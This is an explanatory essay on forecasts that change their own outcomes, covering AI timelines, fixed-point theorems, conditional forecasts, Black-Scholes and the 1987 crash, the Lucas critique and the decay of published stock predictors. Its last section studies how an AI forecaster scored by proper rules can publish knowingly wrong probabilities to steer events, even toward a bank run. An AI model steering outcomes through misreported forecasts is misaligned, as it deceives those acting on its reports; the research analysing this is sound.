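# Forecasts about AI that AI itself changes, and how to score them

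## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked several thousand AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median estimate was 2047, down from 2060 in a survey the year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, compares that estimate with those from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and from models that extrapolate from computing power. Both put their central estimates in the 2030s.

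Forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive can change the arrival date, because companies, governments and investors read them and act on them. Forecasting an eclipse doesn't change when it happens. AI systems also already do part of the research that will determine when highly capable AI arrives. A forecast whose publication or use changes the probability of what it forecasts is a *self-altering forecast*. Researchers call this performative prediction.

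### Four routes

In the most familiar case, people react to a published forecast and their reactions change the outcome. *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Robert Shiller, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2013, worries that frenzied fears of AI taking over human jobs could help cause the losses. For instance, workers who expect to lose their jobs might spend less, and firms that sell less might then cut staff. Forecasts of AI capability can have a similar effect through investment. Sarma and colleagues observe that models of AI progress increasingly influence investment in AI, and investment buys the computing power that progress partly depends on.

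The use of AI can also change the quantity directly, whether or not anyone publishes a forecast. If AI systems write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, more capable systems arrive sooner than they would with human researchers alone. This is a *deployment effect*.

Forecasters often check AI progress against benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Those questions leak into training text, and developers tune their models towards well-known tests, so scores can rise without a matching rise in ability. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning top scores get too close to the maximum to tell good systems apart. A forecast about a benchmark score may therefore come true while the ability people cared about lags behind.

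Finally, AI systems make forecasts that people or programs then act on. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) describes a shop whose software predicts that a product will run out and orders more. The shortage never comes, and the sales record looks exactly like that of a product with steady demand. In a hospital, a model flags a patient, the staff intervene, the patient stays well, and the alert is recorded as a false alarm. If engineers later retrain the software on these records, it learns that these cases carried no risk.

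AI forecasts can also influence people to do what was forecast. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people faced the same choice five times, between taking one closed box and taking that box plus a second one. After each round they saw what an AI had predicted, what they had chosen and what they had won. When the AI predicted "both boxes" every time, participants became more likely to take both, so its accuracy rose over the rounds. When it always predicted "one box", its accuracy stayed roughly level. The game is artificial and the sample small, but because the AI's prediction never varied, any gain in accuracy had to come from changes in what people chose.

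### Why the forecast itself is the harder problem

A deployment effect can be large and hard to estimate, but it is ordinary feedback that a forecaster can include in the model. Suppose human researchers alone would need eight years to reach a milestone, but AI systems double the pace of research after two years. The remaining six years of work then take three, so the milestone is reached after five years. The forecaster may be wrong about the doubling, but that is an ordinary error, and the milestone date is the same whether or not the forecast is published. A forecaster can, at least in principle, handle contaminated benchmarks the same way, by estimating how much of a score comes from leaked questions.

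Suppose a forecaster publicly predicts that an AI milestone is five years away. A government reads the forecast, becomes alarmed and restricts computing power, which delays the milestone to year seven. If the forecaster publishes "seven years" instead, the government might relax, and the milestone would then come sooner. Because the forecast affects the outcome, knowing more about AI research isn't enough to settle the answer. The forecaster can look for a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, or can forecast what happens given a stated reaction.

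An AI system's forecast can change the outcome it predicts if it triggers an order or a treatment, just as a human expert's published warning can. If nobody acts on the forecast, it has no such effect. The reaction sometimes follows a rule the company wrote itself, so at least that part of the feedback loop is known.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948. In his standard example, a bank run, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors withdraw their money, and since no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, it fails. Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, but the term now covers any forecast that helps to make itself true. A *self-defeating forecast* helps to make itself false, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers down another road.

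Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on the audience. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers choosing between two roads. A forecast that powerful AI is near can reach both kinds of audience at once, with investors putting in money because others are doing so and officials responding by slowing development. Nobody can tell from the forecast alone which reaction will be stronger.

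When people act on a forecast, comparing it with events no longer reliably tests whether it was sound. Palacio-Vera notes that events can confirm a false prediction because people believed it, or refute a sound one because they heeded it.

### The 1954 results

Some economists concluded that public forecasting of human affairs was hopeless. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In this view, if the forecaster allows for people's reaction and publishes a new figure, people react to that one too, and so on without end.

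Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). The same year, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog. Both papers concluded that a correct public forecast can exist if the outcome depends *continuously* on the forecast, meaning that a small change in the published figure makes only a small change in what happens.

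Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the argument. Write P for the published forecast and R(P) for the outcome that follows once people have reacted, and let both run from 0 to 1. A fixed point is a value for which

R(P) = P.

In a square plot with P along the bottom and the outcome up the side, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the curve is continuous and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal at least once, and any point where it does is a correct public forecast. A curve with a jump can skip over the diagonal.

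The argument does not depend on repeated adjustments converging. The philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem as saying that a forecaster who keeps adjusting the forecast to the public's reaction will eventually get it right, provided the adjustments converge. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), called this a tempting mistake. In a made-up case where the outcome is always 100% minus the published figure, a forecast of 80% produces 20%, and a revised forecast of 20% produces 80%, so the adjustments never converge. But a forecaster who had worked out the reaction beforehand could have published 50% on the first day and been right.

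There can also be more than one fixed point. When everyone is a tracker, "the depositors will stay" and "the depositors will leave" may each come true if people believe it. Palacio-Vera shows that a correct public forecast is then possible even where no correct private one is, because there is nothing to predict until somebody makes an announcement. In that case, whether the forecast is right depends more on the forecaster's credibility than on their knowledge.

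### A warning for which no number is right

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic with no fixed point, meaning no probability that is still correct once published. Officials act if the published probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, and their action always prevents it. If they do not act, the outbreak always happens.

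No published forecast can be right in this case. A forecast above 50% sets off the response, which prevents the outbreak, so the right figure would have been 0%. At 50% or below, officials do nothing and the outbreak comes, so the right figure would have been 100%. In the drawing, the reaction curve runs along the top of the square to the midpoint and then drops to the bottom, so it never meets the diagonal, where the forecast would equal the resulting probability.

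Even if the response to a forecast only partly prevents the event, every possible forecast can be wrong. In an example from Boeken's (2026) lecture slides, *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, a forecast above 50% triggers a response that cuts the event's chance from 80% to 25%. Any forecast above 50% is therefore too high, and any forecast of 50% or below is too low.

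An accurate forecast can be possible when the audience responds gradually. Suppose Boeken's two probabilities still apply, but the officials are replaced by a thousand firms whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Publishing 30% then moves 30% of the firms to act, and publishing 60% moves 60%. If the risk falls in proportion to the share of firms that respond, the resulting risk is 0.80 − 0.55P, where P is the published forecast. This equals P when P is 0.80 ÷ 1.55, or about 52%. If 52% is published, 52% of the firms respond, which brings the risk down to 52%.

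That figure is correct, but publishing 100% would do more good, because it would prompt every firm to act and cut the risk to 25%. Boeken and colleagues make the general point that a correct forecast need not lead to a desirable outcome.

Palacio-Vera stresses that finding the fixed point requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how much people believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone being able to find it. In this example, if only half of the thousand firms pay any attention to the forecast, the correct figure rises from 52% to about 63%.

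Researchers disagree about how often real reactions are smooth enough for the 1954 theorem to apply. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, held that in most cases of self-defeating prediction at least one correct forecast exists in principle. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), critics such as Richard Henshel think that the assumption of continuous reactions misdescribes society and that the theorem rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved economies with uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

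For AI, the answer probably depends on who responds to the forecast. Thousands of investors who each adjust a little resemble the firms in the example, while a legislature that either passes a law or does not is more like the officials. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans and to tie them to observable indicators, such as the share of AI research that AI systems have automated. These triggers could still cause sudden policy changes. A forecaster can model them like any other feedback because events set them off, but problems arise when the forecast itself is the trigger.

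### Forecasts with a condition attached

In the officials' case, the forecaster can solve the problem by publishing two probabilities of an outbreak, 100% if the officials do not act and 0% if they do. Both stay correct whatever the officials decide after reading them. In Boeken's milder version, the probabilities are 80% and 25%. Each is a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of an outcome given a stated action or circumstance. Climate scientists make such forecasts when they project temperatures for several future emissions scenarios.

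The method works only if the stated condition covers every way the forecast can influence the outcome. Suppose households read "80% if the officials do not act" and voluntarily stay at home. The chance without official action is then no longer 80%, so the forecaster must also include the households' behaviour in the condition. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a forecaster knows only which things influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed only if the conditions block every path from forecast to outcome.

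Two problems remain. Only one of the two forecasts can be checked against what happens, so if the officials act, nobody learns whether 80% was right. The pair also doesn't include the probability that the officials will act. A reader needs that to calculate a single overall probability, and it is the part that the forecast can change.

For someone deciding what to do, though, the pair is usually more useful than the single number. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking how projected AI timelines change under different investment or diplomatic choices.

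### The Brier score

To compare forecasters, one needs a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a probability and the observed outcome into a score. The most common is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (f − y)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

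In Boeken's example, that forecast would be 80%, the true chance if nobody responds. When the forecaster publishes it, the officials respond and the chance drops to 25%. The forecaster scores 0.64 if the event does not happen and 0.04 if it does, so the average score is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.49, almost twice as bad as the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. If the forecaster were instead scored on the conditional forecast that applied, 25% given the response, the average would be about 0.19. This removes the unfairness here, but Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still reward a wrong forecast when the forecast helps determine which condition occurs.

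## Economic models that changed the prices they described

Option pricing is an unusually well-documented case of a model changing the prices it described, because exchanges record prices and anyone can compare them with the model's figures. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option, and Robert C. Merton published another derivation of it. Traders began to use the formula almost at once. Market prices then moved close to the formula's prices, but they moved away again after the stock market crash of October 1987.

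### What the formula predicts

A *call option* gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, the *strike price*, on or before a given date. A *put option* gives the right to sell at a set price. If a call has a strike price of $100, it is worth $20 on the final day if the share price is $120, and nothing if the share price is $90. The formula gives the price of that right today.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a share costs $100 now and will be worth either $120 or $90 in a month, and that borrowing is free. Someone buys two thirds of a share, using $60 of borrowed money and $6.67 of their own. After repaying the loan they have $20 if the share rises and nothing if it falls, which is what the call pays. The call should therefore also cost $6.67, however likely the share is to rise. If it sold for $9, a trader could sell it, put $6.67 of the proceeds into the same share purchase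 and keep $2.33 without any risk.

Black and Scholes worked this out for a share whose price moves continually and at random, so that the trader has to keep adjusting the substitute. The price of a call is then

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] ÷ (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate on a safe loan. N(d) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below d. As in the simple example, the first term is the value of the shares to hold and the second is the amount to borrow. The remaining quantity, σ, is the *volatility*, or how much the share price fluctuates.

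A trader can look up everything in the formula except the volatility. At an interest rate of 5%, the formula price of a six-month option to buy a $100 share for $100 is $6.89 if volatility is 20% and $9.63 if it is 30%. Traders also use the formula to work out volatility from an option's market price. If this option sells for $9.63, its *implied volatility* is 30%.

Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike price. Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, calls this a minimal prediction of the Black-Scholes formula. Economists have used this prediction more than any other to test the formula.

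### From a poor fit to a close one

The Black-Scholes formula was at first only a rough approximation. In *An Equation and its Worlds*, MacKenzie (2003) points out that its assumptions were wildly unrealistic in 1973. They included free trading, unlimited borrowing at the safe rate, and no penalty for selling borrowed shares. Commissions were high, and a Federal Reserve rule stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Black and Scholes had tested their formula against a New York options broker's records and found only an approximate fit. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, its prices were at first even further from the formula than New York's had been.

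*Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, describes the first day of trading for Mathew Gladstein, who had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices. Calls on the exchange were selling for 30 to 40% more than the model's figures. Gladstein phoned Scholes in a panic and told him, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked and told him that the model was right. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money so that he could sell the overpriced options. Such sales push prices down towards the model's figures.

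Black later sold printed sheets of theoretical prices to traders. According to *Performativity in Science: The Rise and Fall of the Black-Scholes Model*, a University of Turku blog post, traders could have used programmed calculators but found typing in the inputs too slow, so they carried the sheets despite some scorn on the trading floor. Black's instructions told subscribers to look for two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Traders called this *spreading*. MacKenzie and Bamford note that spreading narrows the same discrepancy that Rubinstein's tests measured, so it may have helped the formula pass them.

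The formula also helped to make some of its own assumptions true. Regulators had treated options as little better than gambling, and the exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, told MacKenzie that the formula removed that objection. The exchange grew, and trading became easier. Regulators also let professional options dealers buy shares entirely with borrowed money, as long as their holdings stayed close to the amount the formula prescribed. MacKenzie calls this a "delightfully direct loop" because the formula had assumed unlimited borrowing and then helped to make it possible for these dealers.

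Rubinstein measured the formula's fit without guessing the true volatility. He took two options that differed only in strike price and found the single volatility that minimized the larger of the formula's two percentage errors. Whatever the true volatility, the formula must be wrong by at least that minimum on one of the two options. For options on 30 large companies' shares in 1976–78, the error was about 2%. Rubinstein considered that good enough for a working guide, though not for professionals who quote option prices all day.

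He repeated the exercise for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The table gives each year's median error for pairs of calls, one with a strike price about 9% below the index and the other about 9% above it.

| Year | Minimum error on at least one of the two options |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1989 | 7.7% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1991 | 13.1% |
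| 1992 | 15.3% |

The 1970s figure and the later ones come from different options, so the improvement from 2% to 0.7% isn't a clean comparison. The figures showing the deterioration after 1987 are directly comparable because they all come from one market and were calculated with one method.

### October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell about 20%, and futures on the index, which are contracts to buy or sell it at a later date, fell 29%. The Black-Scholes formula assumes that share prices follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which makes extreme movements very rare. MacKenzie and Bamford report that, on this assumption, the chance of the fall in futures was 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

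One application of the formula may have made the crash worse. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that instead of buying a put option, an investor could imitate its protection by trading as the formula prescribes for the option's substitute portfolio, which means selling more as prices fall. Many large funds adopted this *portfolio insurance* during the boom of the 1980s. The formula assumes that a trader's own sales don't move the market. That is roughly true of one fund, but when many funds sell because prices are falling, their sales push prices down further and trigger more sales. On the day of the crash, a futures trader at Leland's firm warned that making all the required sales could drive prices to zero.

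Nobody has established how much portfolio insurance contributed to the fall, as MacKenzie and Bamford acknowledge. They claim only that, to the extent that portfolio insurers' sales deepened the crash, using the formula undermined its own assumptions.

Option prices still reflect the crash. Puts that pay out only after a large fall became much more expensive relative to the formula's prices. In 1986, implied volatility ran from about 18.5% at low strike prices to 17% at high ones, close to the flat line that the formula predicts. By 1992 it ran from about 19% to 12.5%, a pattern Rubinstein called "crash-o-phobia". *Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices* (Jackwerth and Rubinstein, 1996) calculates the probabilities that would make the new prices fair bets. Under these probabilities, a fall of about 36% over a year was about ten times as likely as under the formula's assumptions,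 and a fall of about 46% was about a hundred times as likely. These figures mix what investors expected with what they would pay for protection, so they aren't pure forecasts.

### MacKenzie's four grades of influence

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, distinguishes four ways an economic model can be involved in the economy. The weakest is *generic performativity*, meaning only that traders, officials or other practitioners use the model. A researcher can usually establish this by observing practitioners and checking their software and procedures.

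*Effective performativity* requires that using the model make a difference. That is harder to show, because people may consult a model and then do what they would have done anyway. MacKenzie cites other scholars' suggestion that this happened when the United States government used game theory to design its radio spectrum auctions. Testing for an effect requires comparing the same process with and without the model, and the two situations usually differ in other ways too.

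MacKenzie uses the term *Barnesian performativity*, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, for cases where using a model makes the world more like the model. His main example is spreading in Chicago. Another is the index fund, which buys every share in a market index. A leading theory of share prices implied that investors would all hold the same mix of risky assets. They plainly did not, but economists' ideas encouraged index funds, and the popularity of these funds has brought investors' holdings closer to what the theory implied.

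In the opposite case, *counterperformativity*, using a model makes the world resemble it less. Portfolio insurance is a possible example, and MacKenzie and Bamford add the credit ratings that preceded the banking crisis of 2007–08. Rating agencies let banks download the software that they used to rate bundles of loans, and banks used it to find the highest-paying, and so riskiest, bundle that would still earn a high rating. Subprime mortgage securities then defaulted at around a hundred times the rates assumed in the 2006 model of the agency Standard & Poor's. Those assumptions had been defensible on past experience, but that experience predated banks selecting loans to exploit them.

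These two stronger grades correspond to the self-fulfilling and the self-defeating forecast. MacKenzie avoids the older words partly because "prophecy" suggests that the influence depends on belief. A formula built into a trading procedure can move prices even if the people using it doubt it or have never heard of it. Philosophers, including Maki, have also criticised "performative", which J. L. Austin coined for statements such as "I apologise", where saying the words is the act. MacKenzie and Bamford accept the main point, that prices moved because traders acted on the formula, not merely because it was published.

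People sometimes choose a model because using it makes the outcome it predicts less likely. The Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees every option traded on an American exchange, requires deposits from trading firms based on a risk model. Under a bell-curve model, one volatile day would sharply raise the estimated risk and the required deposits, and firms rushing to raise cash might make the market even more volatile. The corporation therefore adopted a model in which extreme days are fairly common. Its required deposits no longer jump after a bad day, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

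### Was the formula simply right?

The close fit of the 1970s and 1980s may have a simpler explanation. Perhaps the formula was the correct way to price options and traders took a few years to learn it, or perhaps the market became more efficient for other reasons. The Chicago exchange opened at almost the same time as the formula was published, and professionals there competed to trade standard contracts for the first time. That competition alone could have brought inflated prices down, and MacKenzie and Bamford concede that nobody can tell how much of the fall came from each cause.

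MacKenzie also accepts that a formula needs some merit to last. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled their published prices, buyers who trusted them would have steadily lost money and other traders would have exploited the error. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003) attributes the theory's success both to changes in markets that made its assumptions more accurate and to traders' use of it to exploit price differences.

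MacKenzie's main reply to the simpler explanation is that traders who had gradually learned the right prices would not have abandoned them for good after 1987. This rules out the idea that the formula is always right, but a defender can say that the world changed, or that investors' view of it did. *Explaining Asset Pricing Puzzles Associated with the 1987 Market Crash* develops a model in which a crash leads investors to revise their estimate of how likely further crashes are, and option prices shift permanently. This explains the shift without any feedback from the formula to prices.

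Better evidence comes from testing whether option prices before the 1987 crash were correct. *Mispricing of S&P 500 Index Options* (Constantinides, Jackwerth and Perrakis, 2004) compared them with the returns on the index from 1928 to 1985, a period that includes the crash of 1929. Prices before October 1987 followed the formula reasonably well, but they were wrong given that history, in the sense that an investor could have done better by trading against them. This is what one would expect if traders were following the formula, and it counts against the idea that they had learned the right prices. It isn't proof, because the test assumes that investors expected the future to resemble the historical record, and investors who had forgotten 1929 might have set the same prices without any formula.

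A more direct test would compare options that traders priced from Black's sheets with similar options that they priced by other means in the same months. If the market was only becoming more efficient, both groups should have approached the formula together. If use of the formula mattered, the options on the sheets should have moved first, and moved towards the formula even where it was known to be inaccurate. The existing evidence shows that a plausible mechanism was spreading, but not how much it affected prices.

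### The Lucas critique

If the crash altered option prices by changing what investors expected, it was an example of a more general problem that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976 in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Economists would estimate a relation from past data and use it to predict the effects of a new policy. But the relation depends on what people expect, and their expectations depend on the policy, so a relation estimated under one policy can fail under another.

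Take an imaginary country where unemployment follows the rule

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in percent. For years inflation wobbles unpredictably between 1% and 3%, and people reasonably expect 2%. The data show unemployment of 5.5% when inflation is 1%, and 4.5% when it is 3%. An economist who sees only those figures concludes that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, and forecasts that raising inflation to 6% will cut unemployment to 3%.

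The government raises inflation to 6%. In the first year people still expect 2%, so unemployment falls to 3%. Then workers and firms come to expect 6% and build it into wages and prices. The gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and unemployment returns to 5%, with inflation now three times as high. The economist estimated the old relation correctly, but it depended on people expecting 2% inflation, and the policy changed that expectation.

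The forecast could have failed even if the government had kept it secret, because the change of policy altered people's expectations. The problem Lucas identified is therefore broader than a forecast changing its own outcome. The remedy resembles a conditional forecast. The economist models how expectations form, then predicts what would happen under a stated policy. Taylor (2013), in *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, notes that the critique strengthened the case for policy rules, since people can form settled expectations about a rule. He adds that it left many economists thinking that evaluating policy was a "mission impossible", although Lucas had offered an alternative and applied it to inflation, consumption and investment.

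### Ninety-seven published predictors

The influence of Black-Scholes has to be judged from one sequence of events, but McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied many similar cases in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They collected 97 company characteristics that academic papers had shown to predict which shares would outperform others. Each finding implies a forecast that buying the favoured shares and selling the others short will make money. Publication can make that forecast fail, because traders who read the paper buy the same shares, which raises their price and lowers the return for later buyers.

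The returns do shrink after publication, but that alone doesn't show that publication caused the decline. Researchers try many characteristics and publish those that worked, some of them by luck. Luck doesn't carry over into new data, so returns would shrink even if nobody read the papers.

To separate the two causes, McLean and Pontiff divided each predictor's history into three periods: the data the original researchers used, the time from the end of those data until the paper's publication, and the time after publication. In the second period, luck no longer inflates returns, but most traders don't yet know of the finding. Compared with the original data, returns were 26% lower in the second period and 58% lower in the third.

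The 26% is the most that luck can account for, because some traders may have heard of the findings early, from drafts or conferences, and begun to compete the profit away. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 points of the 58% drop to trading prompted by publication. If luck explains less than 26 points, publication explains more than 32, up to 58 if luck explains nothing. The $32 drop is about 43% of the $74 that a strategy earned just before publication.

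The range holds only if nothing else reduced returns between the second period and the third. Trading has become cheaper and faster, which could erode any strategy's returns, published or not. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* found that the year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how far strategies' risk-adjusted returns fell. Returns fell further for strategies published later, which could mean either that more traders were competing or that the original results owed more to luck. Other economists have since used computers to search data for strategies that had done well in the past, whether or not anyone had published them. Returns on those strategies fell about as much as returns on the published ones, which makes it harder to attribute the full 32 points to publication.

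Other findings by McLean and Pontiff do fit the trading explanation. Returns fell further for predictors that had looked most profitable, and so presumably attracted the most traders, and held up better in shares that are risky or hard to trade. The size of the effect is less certain. In a January 2013 draft covering 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated the decline at about 10% before publication and 35% after it, a gap of 25 points. Both declines were larger in the final paper, but the gap changed much less.

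This method needs many similar forecasts, each with a known publication date. In any given year, some predictors have been published and others haven't, so a researcher can compare the two groups in the same market and under the same trading costs. Black-Scholes allowed no such comparison because it was a single formula, and traders got it just as their exchange opened. The best-known forecasts about computing and AI have the same weakness. Moore's law is a single forecast of steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and a whole industry planned around it. Similarly, a fall in share prices after one AI scenario is a single event.

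## Scoring a forecaster who can move the outcome

An organisation that wants honest forecasts can pay its forecasters by score. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. That holds only if the report can't affect the event, an assumption that the computer scientist John McCarthy spelled out in 1956. When people react to forecasts, a forecaster who can predict the reaction may score better by publishing a figure they know to be wrong.

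Some forecasters are now AI systems that learn from such scores. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes AI agents that forecast events and are both trained and evaluated with proper scoring rules. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) rewards language models using *strictly* proper rules, under which any report other than the true belief scores worse on average. A system that has learned to get the best possible score could become a problem once people act on its forecasts.

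### Two worked examples

Let p be the probability that a forecaster publishes, and q the true chance of the event once people have reacted. Suppose that

q = 0.1 + 0.7p.

The event might be a run on a bank, which becomes more likely the more likely the forecast makes it look. The fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is one third. The forecaster's *loss* is the Brier score they can expect on average:

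loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

| Published forecast | Resulting chance | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 20% | 24% | 0.184 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.222 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.256 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The honest report has a loss of 0.222. Forecasting a 0% chance of a run cuts the loss to 0.1, even though a run then happens 10% of the time. Forecasting 100% also gives a lower loss than the honest report.

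To see why, split the loss into two parts:

loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is the loss that even a perfect forecast would have because the event is uncertain. This loss is largest when the chance is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A forecaster who can't change q can only reduce the error, but this one can also make the event more predictable. Forecasting 0% adds 0.01 of error but cuts the second part from 0.222 to 0.09.

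With a self-defeating forecast, the distortion can be much smaller. Suppose that reporting p makes the true chance q = 0.6 − 0.4p. Reporting the fixed point, 42.9%, gives a loss of 0.2449. The best-scoring report is 44.4%, which lowers the true chance to 42.2% and the loss to 0.2444. By slightly overstating the risk, the forecaster prompts a little more precaution, which moves the true chance further from 50%.

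Choosing a report for its effect on the event, or *steering*, isn't always harmful. In the bank example, saying 0% makes a run less likely than the honest forecast would. But the Brier score depends only on how predictable the event becomes, so it can also favour a disaster. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts bank runs. In their formula,

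q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. The Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank. The best-scoring report of all is 100%, which raises the chance of a run to about 95% and brings the loss down to 0.054.

### Why the honest report almost never scores best

A forecaster at the fixed point has no error. If they shade the report by a tiny amount, the error part of the loss barely rises, because it is the square of a tiny number, while the uncertainty part changes in proportion to the shading. So a small lie in the right direction always lowers the expected loss, unless the fixed point is exactly 50%, where the uncertainty part is flat, or people don't react to small changes in the forecast near the fixed point.

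Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth, strictly proper scoring rules in general. If people's reactions are drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point is zero, excluding reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

A forecaster seeking the best score will misreport by only a limited amount. Let L be the most that the true chance can move, in percentage points, when the report moves by one point. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the best-scoring report differs from the resulting chance by at most L times the report's distance from 50%. In the self-defeating example, L is 0.4 and the report is 5.6 points from 50%, so the limit is 2.2 points, which equals the error. If L is 0.1, the error cannot exceed five points.

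In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors on yes-or-no questions reach this limit for values of L up to 0.5. For questions with five possible outcomes, they tried 948 random reaction functions. The straight-line distance between the reported and true sets of probabilities averaged 0.10 and was usually well inside the limit. The reaction functions were linear, so these figures only suggest how large such errors might be in practice.

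For yes-or-no questions, another scoring rule can make the error as small as the organisation likes, provided it knows a value for L. The rule has to punish errors heavily compared with what it pays for making the event more predictable, and it has to do so at every probability. Oesterheld and colleagues achieve this with exponential functions. One rule of this type, for which higher scores are better, pays

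e^(kp) × (1/k + 1 − p) if the event happens, and e^(kp) × (1/k − p) if it does not.

The best-scoring report then differs from the true chance by at most L/k. If L is 0.5, setting k to 50 keeps the error within one percentage point.

The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With k at 50, the same small misreport is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near one probability and a few cents near the other. An AI system trained on the rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that any rule this accurate has stakes that vary in this way.

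For questions with three or more possible answers, such as whether a milestone will arrive before 2030, in the 2030s or later, no proper rule can do the same. If the organisation knows only a limit on the forecast's influence, some error remains possible under every proper rule. When the influence is small, this error is at least proportional to it.

### Learning from outcomes, or steering them

A forecaster who learns from experience can end up at the honest figure. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) distinguish two goals in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that introduced the term. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss of any model once each model's effect on the data is counted. For the Brier score, a stable forecast is a fixed point. In the first bank example, the stable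 forecast is one third and the optimal one is 0%.

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither property implies the other. It compares the optimal forecaster to the leader in a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which one player moves first, knowing the others will respond.

Retraining can lead to the stable forecast. If the forecaster in the bank example starts at 0%, they see runs happen 10% of the time. They publish 10% and the rate rises to 17%, then they publish 17% and it rises to about 22%. The figures eventually level off at one third. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down like this if people's reactions are mild enough and the loss function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough. Without those conditions it may never settle, as in Grunberg and Modigliani's case of an outcome that is always 100% minus the forecast.

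Whether an AI forecaster learns to steer depends partly on how developers train it. If they adjust the model after each forecast so that it would have predicted the observed outcome better, they treat the outcome as given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this pushes the model towards fixed points. Some reinforcement learning methods instead make a model more likely to repeat whichever forecasts scored well. If those forecasts scored well because they changed the event, the model learns to steer. Developers who train many versions and keep the one with the best total score may also unintentionally select for steering.

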